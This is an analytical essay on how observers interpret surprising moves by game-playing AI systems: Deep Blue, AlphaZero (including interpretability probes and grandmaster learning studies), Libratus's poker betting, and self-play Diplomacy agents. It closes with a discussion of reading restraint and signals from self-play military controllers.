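His assumption led him to resign a game he could have drawn, which lost him half a point. Deep Blue had let him force a draw by giving check repeatedly, but neither player saw it. Fans analyzing the game on the internet did, and his team told him the next day. Greengard explained that against a human opponent, Kasparov would have thought a mistake possible and tried the line. Against Deep Blue, he felt there was "no way the computer would allow that". Campbell had the same theory. The evidence that Kasparov overestimated the machine is much stronger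 here than in the first game, because it comes from his own aide.

Popular accounts later combined the two games into one story. TIME says a glitch may have produced the surprising move that made Kasparov suspect cheating. It relied on a *Wired* article by Finley, who places the move either at the end of the first game or at the beginning of the second. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for "an incredibly refined move", then reports that a bug produced it. But the bug affected the 44th move of the first game. Seirawan describes a player who defends while ahead to remove any hint of counterplay, which fits the bishop move in the second game. That move came from a search that was working properly.

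### Purpose seen in an error, and error seen in a purpose

Kasparov's resignation is the clearest case of somebody mistaking an error for a purposeful move. Deep Blue had reached the position by mistake, but he assumed that the machine had checked it. The commentators who hesitated over AlphaGo's bad moves in the fourth game came close to the same mistake, and so perhaps did Google when it described a doubtful move in the fifth as possibly creative. The commentators made the opposite mistake when they took AlphaGo's purposeful move 167 for an error, as did TIME and Finley when they attributed Deep Blue's best play to a glitch.

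Kasparov made a different mistake about the bishop move. He understood its purpose, and Nunn's analysis supports his reading, but he suspected that a person, not the program, had chosen it.

An observer who tries not to mistake purposeful moves for errors will more often mistake errors for purposeful moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong program plays 98 sound moves and two errors in a game. Experts find four of the sound moves baffling, and both of the errors. If they call every baffling move an error, they are wrong four times out of six. If they trust every baffling move, they are wrong only twice, so trust is the better policy. But they then miss every error the program makes, and an opponent who could have exploited one, as Kasparov could have, does not. As the program improves, trust becomes more accurate on average, and the remaining errors become harder to notice.

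To do better than either policy, the experts need evidence besides the move. In these cases it came mostly from the people who ran the program or from analysis after the game. Hassabis had the win estimate, Hsu and Campbell knew about the bug, and IBM had Deep Blue's logs. During the match, Kasparov asked for the logs to be sealed so he could examine them afterward. He later received the log for the disputed move, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed to reach a conclusion. The appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating. According to Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Kasparov withdrew the accusation in a 2016 interview after studying his own play and the computer's. But his book *Deep Thinking*, published 20 years after the match, still set out detailed suspicions of human intervention, according to strategy+business' review, *The Sore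 Loser and the Supercomputer*.

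## AlphaZero's chess sacrifices and what grandmasters learned from them

Chess players have had years to study AlphaZero's games, and researchers have examined the network that produced them. This is one of the best chances people have had to work out the purpose of a self-play system's strange moves. Kasparov, by contrast, had to make sense of Deep Blue during a match, with little evidence beyond its moves.

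### Nine hours of training and a thousand games

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports that AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone in about nine hours. Google used 5,000 of its specialized processors (TPUs) to generate self-play games and 16 newer ones to adjust the network. AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on a lucky run.

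DeepMind had announced the program a year earlier, after a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew the rest and lost none. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that some people contested the conditions of that match. The *Science* paper reports a longer match of 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship, and AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs and 44 cores. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

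AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, according to Pete's Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. That gave it about 57 percent of the points. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish, against a Stockfish with a library of prepared openings, and in games that started from the openings people play most.

AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so in that match it looked at roughly one ten-thousandth as many positions. The hardware is hard to compare, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero does far more computation on each position. But a program that examines so few positions has to judge them well, and people found AlphaZero's judgments strange.

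### Two pawns for two bishops

Chess players keep a rough count of material, with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop about three, a rook five and a queen nine. A sacrifice gives up material for something the count leaves out, such as an attack or freer pieces. Human players sacrifice too, usually when they can see roughly how they will get the material back.

One of the games that Silver and colleagues published in 2017 shows how long AlphaZero could wait to benefit from a sacrifice. Playing White, it pushed a pawn on move 7 to a square where Stockfish could take it. After some exchanges it was one pawn down on move 9 and two down on move 15, and it had also traded a knight for a bishop. On move 18 it let Stockfish's queen take its other knight, and two moves later it took Stockfish's other bishop. AlphaZero now had two bishops against Stockfish's two knights, one of which had not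 yet moved, while the other had retreated to the square in front of it.

Neither side captured anything for the next 15 moves. AlphaZero brought its queen, a bishop and a rook toward Stockfish's king, and Stockfish's queen retreated to its first rank. Between moves 36 and 39, the players traded queens and AlphaZero regained both pawns, more than 20 moves after falling two pawns behind. It was a pawn ahead by move 51 and won on move 70 with two extra pawns. Someone counting only material would have preferred Stockfish's position for most of the first half of the game.

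The first pawn sacrifice had a human precedent. *AlphaZero's Mind-Blowing Chess Strategy*, an analysis on the chess site Lichess of what appears to be the same game, identifies the opening as the Polugaevsky gambit, named after a player who had used it in a well-known game against Viktor Korchnoi. The second sacrifice was AlphaZero's addition. A grandmaster watching would probably have understood move 7 at once, but would have had to work out the purpose of the second sacrifice from the position.

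Dana Mackenzie went through three of the ten games in the 2017 paper on his blog. In each, AlphaZero gave up a piece, and the full compensation did not emerge for at least 15 or 20 moves. He thought the three games were very similar to one another and almost unlike any others he had seen. He attributed this to the difference between AlphaZero and programs that work through moves and replies and then score the resulting positions.

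Stockfish also misjudged such plans. In another published game, AlphaZero played Black and gave up pawns early on. On move 22, according to the website Logical Chess, it left another pawn alone and gave its king an escape square instead. Stockfish kept playing for pawns, and on move 25 it gave up a knight to escape an attack on its king that had been building for several moves. The Logical Chess annotator thinks almost any grandmaster would have moved the knight to safety and run into the attack. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible, because moving the knight is the natural way to save a piece and the danger comes from a bishop move that looks like a blunder.

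These games are a selection. DeepMind published ten from the first match and 210 chess games from the later matches, from which the grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked the best 20. They show that AlphaZero's sacrifices could pay off after 20 moves, but not how often it sacrificed or how many sacrifices led only to one of the 839 draws.

### The words grandmasters found

*Game Changer* (2019), by Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, is the fullest human analysis of the games and draws on thousands of them. It sorts AlphaZero's play into themes such as active pieces, secure posts for knights, and the advance of the pawn on the edge of the board toward the enemy king. One chapter covers "sacrifices for time, space and damage". A player who gives up a pawn may gain time if the opponent uses moves to take it, gain space for other pieces, or damage the pawns that shelter a king.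 These are all ordinary chess ideas that human players already had names for.

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* results, quotes Sadler as saying that the program played with a "very human sense of consistent purpose". He contrasted it with older engines, which he said could drift in positions that offered nothing concrete to calculate. Kasparov saw a dynamic style like his own. *Game changer* (Keene, 2019), a review of Sadler and Regan's book, reports that they reached the same conclusion, because AlphaZero attacks, sacrifices and seeks the initiative while keeping its own king safe.

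AlphaZero's style was easier to understand than many of its individual moves. A grandmaster who thinks of Kasparov will expect an attack when AlphaZero gives up a pawn, and will often be right without knowing how the attack will work. The comparison can also hide the ways AlphaZero plays unlike Kasparov or any other human. Yoshiharu Habu, a shogi champion, had no such comparison when he saw AlphaZero move its king to the center of the board. The move went against shogi theory and seemed to a human to endanger the king, yet AlphaZero stayed in control. Habu described this without claiming to know why it worked.

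Some of these lessons also reached junior players. Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge's *game changer pawn sacrifices and knight manoeuvres* advises them to look for pawns they can sacrifice to open lines toward the enemy king, but adds that they will never analyze the positions as deeply as AlphaZero did. Pupils who copy the sacrifices without the calculation behind them will sometimes do so in positions where the sacrifice doesn't work.

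### Human concepts inside the network

When a grandmaster says that AlphaZero gave up a pawn for space, this describes the board but doesn't establish that anything in the program corresponds to "space". McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such correspondences (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

They took 100,000 games at random from a database of human chess and fed positions from them to AlphaZero's network. For each position they recorded the activations, the numbers that the network's internal layers compute on the way to its output. They then tried to predict the value of a human concept from a weighted sum of these numbers:

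$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

Here z is the list of activations in one layer, w the list of weights, b a constant and ĉ the predicted value of the concept. This method, called a linear probe, included a penalty that kept most of the weights at or near zero. The concepts came mainly from Stockfish's scoring rules, which measure things like material, king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and threats. The researchers wrote another 116, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They scored each probe on positions it had not seen, where 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than always guessing the average.

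The probes recovered many concepts from the network's activations. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 in the middle layers of a well-trained network. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was computing at least one move ahead before any search began. As baselines, the researchers trained probes on random targets and on the raw position instead of the activations.

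Other concepts were hard or impossible to recover. The number of pawns on the same color of square as a player's bishop scored poorly at every stage of training, and a few concepts stayed close to zero. Most of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their penalty was partly responsible, because a board has many pawns and information about them may be spread over more activations than the probe could use. The network may therefore contain a concept that a probe fails to find. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the concept, since the probe may have found something that tends to accompany it.

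When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's win estimate from piece counts alone, the value of each piece settled close to the one in beginners' books. On average, then, the network valued a pawn much as a human player does. Material was also the first thing that the win estimate came to depend on in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. DeepMind's announcement says that AlphaZero seems to place less value on material than people do, but its sacrifices are better explained by positions in which other considerations outweighed the pawn. An observer has to recognize those considerations to follow the move.

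Kramnik also compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, using 100 games from each of three pairings. An early version often lost material because it misjudged exchanges. A version trained for 32,000 steps understood material but underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of one trained for 64,000. A version trained for 128,000 steps sometimes accepted those sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik's account, which he wrote before he saw the probe results, agrees with the order in which the probes found the concepts. It also means that some of AlphaZero's sacrifices succeeded only because the opponent could not yet defend against them.

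The team found a habit that nobody could have predicted from the training method. They trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of the networks gave about 90 percent probability to moving a knight, and the other two gave nearly as much to moving an edge pawn. The two moves are about equally good, so there was no deeper reason for each network's preference. Someone who had learned one network's habits could therefore have been wrong about another's.

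### Looking for concepts without names

A probe can find only the concepts that people already know how to define. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that *Game Changer* has the same limitation because it interprets AlphaZero through human ideas. They instead tried to extract concepts without naming them first.

They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favored ideas that the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines that it had rated clearly worse. The assumption was that the chosen line contained more of some concept than the rejected lines did. They represented the concept as a direction v in the space of activations and found it by solving

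$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of v favors concepts that use few activations. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They first tested the method on concepts that people had labeled. In the layer they relied on most, the inequality held for 99 percent of unseen cases when the concept was the presence of a certain piece, and for 76 percent when the concepts came from Stockfish's scoring rules.

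Most of the directions the researchers found were useless for teaching, so they applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained this student on some of those positions, and tested it on others. If it improved much more than a student trained on random positions, it had learned something specific. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

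The second filter was for novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. AlphaZero's games produced more independent directions of activation in the two layers the team later searched, about 5 percent more in one and 3 percent more in the other. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than directions from human games, however many directions they allowed. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

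"Novel" here means only that a pattern is rarer in the positions people reach, because AlphaZero's own network processed both sets of games. This doesn't rule out that a grandmaster has thought of it. Schut and colleagues say that one of the ideas in their first example, a bishop move that provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, is familiar from human play. AlphaZero used that weakness for an unusual purpose.

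### Four grandmasters, before and after

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth between 2600 and 2700, so all were among the strongest players in the world. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they chose a move in every position. In the second they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation, but no explanation in words. In the third they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

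An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, and readers can work out the counts from the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved the second set without having seen AlphaZero's solutions, and the researchers say that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. If the second set was easier, part of the gain did not come from learning. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and needs repeating with more players.

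In one early puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where a pawn could chase it away, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the shelter of Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. Four moves later, in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. On new puzzles for this concept, the same player went from none correct out of four to two.

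Another concept did not transfer. It involved the kind of sacrifice AlphaZero is famous for, in which a player has less material than the opponent but plays for space and active pieces. Before the training, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, although not all of its follow-up. In a puzzle after the training, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board instead of trying to regain material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black's best reply, a rook move, held on to the extra material. AlphaZero's search had considered the same reply but judged the rook to be badly placed, giving material less weight than the grandmaster did.

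In other puzzles too, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues speculate that the players fell back on familiar strategies. They propose that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, such as bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero formed its own. On this view, a grandmaster can know every idea in a sacrifice and still misjudge it by thinking one of them doesn't apply in that position.

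In one position, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop to attack the king, but the attack led only to a draw. AlphaZero instead made a quiet pawn move and kept an advantage. The grandmaster then admitted that the decision to sacrifice had been "too emotional". Anyone who had learned from AlphaZero's famous games to expect a sacrifice would have misread the program here.

### Professional players outside the laboratory

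The four grandmasters studied solutions that researchers had selected for them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked more broadly at Go, analyzing more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each professional's move and after the program's own choice, then compared the two. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played unprecedented moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

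The Go evidence is far more extensive than the puzzle experiment, but it compares different periods, and other things about professional Go may have changed at the same time. The improvement was also measured with a program of the kind that professionals had begun to study, so some of it could come from players adopting the program's preferences among moves of nearly equal value. Sharing those preferences would still help an observer predict such a program's moves.

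There is less evidence for chess. Schut and colleagues say researchers have only begun to ask whether players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas. In *A model Grunfeld for White*, Sadler calls one pawn advance typical of AlphaZero and says that Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, often uses the same plan. Sadler does not say that Carlsen learned it from AlphaZero, and a strong player could have found it independently.

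### What made the learning possible

Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's sacrifices after its games were published. Sadler and Regan had thousands of games to compare, and Kramnik needed 100 from each pairing to describe how two versions differed. He could hardly have told a habit from an accident in a single game.

The researchers also had access to AlphaZero itself, and they needed its activations and search to create the probes and puzzles. The *Science* paper traced a single decision from a hundred simulations to a million and showed that AlphaZero had considered advancing one pawn before it settled on another. People outside DeepMind can do similar work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built to the same design.

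Because the rules of chess do not change, a lesson from one game applies to the next, and anyone can check it with another strong program. Everybody also knew AlphaZero's objective, which alone could explain a puzzling move. In one drawn position, AlphaZero made a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster pointed out that other moves carried no risk and would have given a human opponent a chance to go wrong. But AlphaZero had trained only against an equal opponent, and against perfect play every drawing move is worth the same. The grandmaster understood the move from AlphaZero's objective but still thought it was the wrong one to play against a person.

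Finally, people had time to learn from AlphaZero, which a crisis would be least likely to allow. *Game Changer* appeared more than a year after the first match. The grandmasters in the experiment had a fixed amount of time for each puzzle, and Schut and colleagues think the players might have learned more without the limit. They would also have liked to let the players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

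## Diplomacy and poker: self-play among players who must read each other

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, and neither player needs the other's help. Poker players hide their cards. Diplomacy, a board game about the powers of Europe, nearly forces its seven players to help one another, although only one can win outright. Strange play by self-play programs beat professionals at poker but fared badly among human players in Diplomacy, because self-play offers a guarantee in games like poker that it doesn't offer in games like Diplomacy.

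### When a system can ignore its opponent's habits

The guarantee covers games between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Sound self-play methods for such games settle on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve by changing strategy alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain what this buys. If the game is balanced, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does:

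$$\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi^{*}, \pi_2) = v$$

Here π* is the player's equilibrium strategy, π₂ is any strategy the opponent might use, u is the player's average result, and v is the value of the game, which is zero when the game is balanced.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrate this with a game called Coin Toss. One player sees how a coin has landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling heads earns her 50 cents, and selling tails costs her 50 cents. If she plays on, her opponent guesses how the coin landed, and she loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong. An opponent who always guesses heads loses 75 cents a game on average, and one who always guesses tails loses 25 cents. But if he guesses heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest, playing on earns her the same on average as selling, so he breaks even without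 needing to know how she thinks.

For the same reason, habits that a player doesn't share with its opponent do little harm in such games. McGrath and colleagues found that four AlphaZero networks had settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, but a sound reply stays sound whatever habits the opponent has learned.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and the outcome can depend on the habits each player has learned. Suppose two ships meet in a narrow channel. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A controller that trains against its own copy will settle on one rule and then never collide with it. Another navy's controller may settle on the opposite rule with the same perfect record, and the two will collide when they first meet. If training could end in any of k equally good rules, two separately trained controllers would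 match only one time in k.

Such a rule is a convention, a shared habit that could have been different. Self-play can't reveal which convention strangers use, and Bakhtin and colleagues say this is true even with unlimited computing power. They give the example of a system that learned to communicate only with copies of itself, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

A crisis between two states has two players, like chess, but their motives are mixed. Each side wants to come out ahead, and both want to avoid a war that would leave them worse off, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

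The guarantee also fails with more than two players, even in poker. New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players* describes an experiment by Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta, in which two bots that played close to equilibrium faced a third that raised recklessly. The reckless bot lost a little, one near-equilibrium bot won a lot, and the other lost heavily. Self-play has still produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

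### Libratus and its bets

In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals at a Pittsburgh casino. Each player holds two private cards and shares five face-up cards with the opponent. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips in each of four rounds of betting. Libratus beat each of the four professionals, winning nearly $1.8 million in play money over 20 days, or about $14.70 a hand.

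Libratus learned without human games, playing simulated hands against itself and acting at random at first. After each hand, the training procedure compared what each action would have earned with what the current strategy had earned on average. It added the difference, called regret, to a running total for that action, and actions with higher totals became more likely. As the average regret shrinks toward zero, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

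Self-play decided how often Libratus used each bet size, but it didn't choose most of the sizes. Brown and Sandholm based them roughly on the bets that earlier poker programs had made most often, and a separate algorithm picked some of the early ones. Some of the program's strangeness was deliberate, because they also had it shift all its sizes up or down by a random amount of up to 8 percent from hand to hand. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, says that this made Libratus difficult to play against.

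The professionals had not seen betting quite like Libratus's. Jason Les told GeekWire (2017) about bets of 250 and 500 percent of the pot, the money already at stake in the hand, and about a $19,000 bet into a pot of about $2,000. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, reports bets of up to twenty times the pot. Dong Kim, who did best of the four, said in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that most people use one or two bet sizes, while Libratus used perhaps 10 or 15. It used some of them in situations where he had thought they made no sense.

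New Equipment Digest observed that such betting would look reckless in a person and would cost money in the long run. The professionals could also have suspected a flaw. Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, had lost $732,000 over 80,000 hands in 2015, and one of its faults was bluffing at the wrong moments. But halfway through the match against Libratus, Kim said he felt as if his opponent could see his cards, though he added that he wasn't accusing it of cheating, according to Nautilus. Kasparov had gone further in 1997, suspecting that a person had chosen Deep Blue's best move.

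### How often a good player bluffs

A bluff is a bet with a weak hand, made in the hope that the opponent will fold (give up the pot). Brown and Sandholm point out that any competitive strategy has to include bluffs, but that always bluffing would be a bad one. A short calculation gives the right share of bluffs in a simple case. Suppose that in the last round of betting, the pot is P and one player bets B. The opponent, the caller, can pay B to see the cards or can fold. The bettor has either a hand that always wins or a bluff that always loses, and a share q of these bets are bluffs.

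A caller who catches a bluff wins the pot and the bet, P + B. A caller who runs into a strong hand loses B. Folding earns nothing, so calling and folding are equally good when

$$q(P+B) - (1-q)B = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{B}{P+2B}$$

If the bettor bluffs more often than this, the caller should always call, and if less often, the caller should always fold. At exactly this share, calling and folding do equally well on average. The caller also has to call often enough to stop the bettor from bluffing with every weak hand. A bluff wins P when the caller folds and loses B when the caller calls, so it breaks even when the caller calls P/(P + B) of the time.

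| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often to call |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| $19,000 into $2,000 | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Twenty times the pot | 20/41, about 49% | 1/21, about 5% |

As the bet grows, the bluffing share approaches one half. The largest, most startling bet is therefore almost equally likely to come from a very strong hand or a worthless one, and a wrong call against it costs the most. Libratus's real strategy covered four rounds and many kinds of hand, so its shares would have differed, but there too the size of a well-balanced bet gives the caller no reason to prefer calling to folding.

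In Bayesian terms, the caller can know the likelihoods exactly and still be unable to decide. The professionals came closer to knowing them than the people who first saw move 37 did. Every evening they received the day's hands, including Libratus's cards in hands that somebody had folded. They studied them for hours with software and outside help, and coordinated their bets to test for weaknesses. Les told New Equipment Digest that they found specific weaknesses in the first few days and attacked them until they disappeared. Overnight, Libratus had been calculating better responses to the bet sizes its opponents used most. But even from a complete copy of its strategy, they would have learned only how often a given bet was a bluff.

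Libratus also revealed nothing through its timing, because Brown and Sandholm had designed it so that its pauses did not depend on its cards. People tend to think longer when more money is at stake, and a player's pauses can reveal something about the cards, which makes them an index in Jervis's sense. Libratus was slowest on small pots, because more chips remained to bet and it had more possibilities to calculate. Someone who took a long pause as worry about a weak hand would have wrongly assumed that Libratus paused for the same reasons people do.

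Libratus's betting looks strange partly because it hides information, and partly because people usually stick to bet sizes they can manage. Every bet size needs its own balance of strong hands and bluffs, so a player who uses 15 sizes has to keep 15 balances at once. Les tried to adapt some of Libratus's irregular betting to his own game and said that people lack the mental capacity for it.

### One self-play agent among six strangers

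Diplomacy players start with three or four units each on a map of Europe and win by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centers. Everyone writes orders, then reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. The no-press version forbids conversation, so ordering a unit to support a neighbor's attack is about as close as a player can come to proposing an alliance. The support counts only if it matches the move the neighbor ordered.

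Experienced players often end in a draw. Researchers then score each player by

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where C is the number of supply centers a player controls. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3 percent. The shares always add up to 100 percent, so the seven players as a group have nothing to gain together, but any two of them can gain at the expense of the other five.

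In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, starting from random networks. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but because Diplomacy players move simultaneously, DORA calculated an approximate equilibrium among promising orders for the current turn instead of searching ahead move by move.

Researchers first trained DORA on a two-player variant, France against Austria, and invited top players of that variant to practice against it before the official games. DORA scored 87 percent over 26 games, or 78 percent after a correction that reduces the effect of luck. It won all 13 games as Austria. However, a program trained only to beat DORA won about nine games in ten. The guarantee of being unbeatable holds only for an exact equilibrium, which DORA had merely approximated.

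For the full game, the researchers trained a new DORA and put one agent at a table with six copies of another. One opponent was SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). SearchBot starts from a policy that imitates human players and improves on it by calculation, and it had ranked in the top 2 percent of players on a popular Diplomacy website. DORA also played DipNet, a weaker program trained on human games, and a second DORA trained in the same way from a different random start.

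| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3 percent as the outsider among six copies of the other. So did two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting points. Skill alone can't explain these results, because an agent that did badly as the outsider would then have done well with the roles reversed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run had probably reached its own equilibrium. Six copies of one agent coordinate their attacks and supports, and the outsider's orders don't fit. Skill still matters somewhat, since DORA did well among six DipNets.

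DORA later played 50 games in the 2022 paper's tournament, each against six people who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. It averaged 13 percent, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. This is consistent with average play but far from beating top players, which DORA's counterpart had done in a two-player game on the same map.

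Three Diplomacy experts then examined finished games without knowing which agent had played them. One called DORA's opening as Russia "bonkers". The same expert noted that when DORA played Turkey in one game, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia wouldn't attack. The expert added that DORA didn't seem to allow for vindictiveness, the tendency of people to retaliate after an attack even when this isn't their best move. DORA's own copies had presumably never done so. Another expert thought DORA invited its own demise by picking fights where it had no business and failing to cooperate with its neighbors. But the experts also found blunders that had nothing to do with cooperation, so a player facing DORA had to distinguish an unfamiliar convention from a plain mistake. Even with whole games to study, the experts could only infer what DORA expected.

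### Anchoring self-play to human games

Starting the training from a human-like policy didn't solve the problem, because the policy drifted away from human play as self-play went on. A method called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a penalty to hold the policy in place. The agent i tries to maximize

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

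where u is the agent's expected score, π_i its policy, and π_{-i} the policies of the other players. The anchor τ is a policy that has learned to imitate people, D_KL measures how far the agent's policy departs from the anchor, and λ sets the price of departing. Once the calculation has settled, the probability of an action a with expected score Q is approximately proportional to

$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

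Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose a familiar order 90 percent of the time and an odd one 10 percent, and that the odd order scores 0.02 higher. The agent plays the odd order about 12 percent of the time when λ is 0.1, about 45 percent when λ is 0.01, and almost always when λ is 0.0001.

Bakhtin and colleagues extended the method and trained two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. During training, each player's λ came from a range of values, simulating a mix of conventional and calculating players. In real games, Diplodocus made most of its own choices with a λ of 0.0001, which is almost no penalty for departing from human-like play. So it seems to have played well with humans largely because it had learned to expect human-like behavior from others, and it was still free to surprise them when that helped.

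The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent over 50 games each in the tournament with humans, about twice DORA's score. They ranked first and third among participants with at least five games. The margins of error were wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. All three experts picked a Diplodocus agent both as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

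The experts disagreed about Diplodocus. One called the version with the looser anchor exceptional, while another called it very weak because it abandoned its own position for questionable adventures. They had looked at different games, which may explain part of the disagreement. Anchoring had made the agent a better partner, but the third expert said that this version, though it signaled alliances in human ways, also made some moves that were stronger than a person's and that nobody would expect from a person.

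Meta, which had employed most of the Diplodocus team, also published Cicero in 2022. It combined human-anchored planning with a language model to play the full game, in which players negotiate by private message. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average across 40 anonymous online games. Cicero could state the purpose of a move in English, but the other players still had to decide whether to believe what it said.

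### Restraint and warning from a self-play system

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a warning that helps the opponent avoid something hurts the player who gave it by the same amount, so training does not reward honest warnings. A military simulator that scores each engagement as a win or a loss is such a game. If a controller trained in it holds back during a crisis, it may only be waiting for a better position. A crisis manager who reads the pause as restraint would be assuming a motive that the controller's training never rewarded.

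Engineers could instead build a simulator that penalizes both sides heavily for a clash. Restraint would then score better, and copies of the controller might develop ways of offering it. But the form of the offer would be arbitrary, like the side of the channel on which ships pass. Copies might learn, for example, to treat a short withdrawal followed by a return at half speed as a proposal to keep apart. A rival captain would see only boats leaving and coming back. A rival's own self-play system might also miss the proposal, since even two DORAs trained by the same method could not work together.

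A familiar gesture can also be uninformative. The 2022 tournament included BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against imitations of human players. One expert thought a few of its signaling moves exceptional. But it made such moves toward every other power, which the expert considered equivalent to not signaling, and it still attacked when it saw an opportunity. The other players could learn little from BRBot's offers of friendship because it was about equally likely to make them to future allies and future victims.

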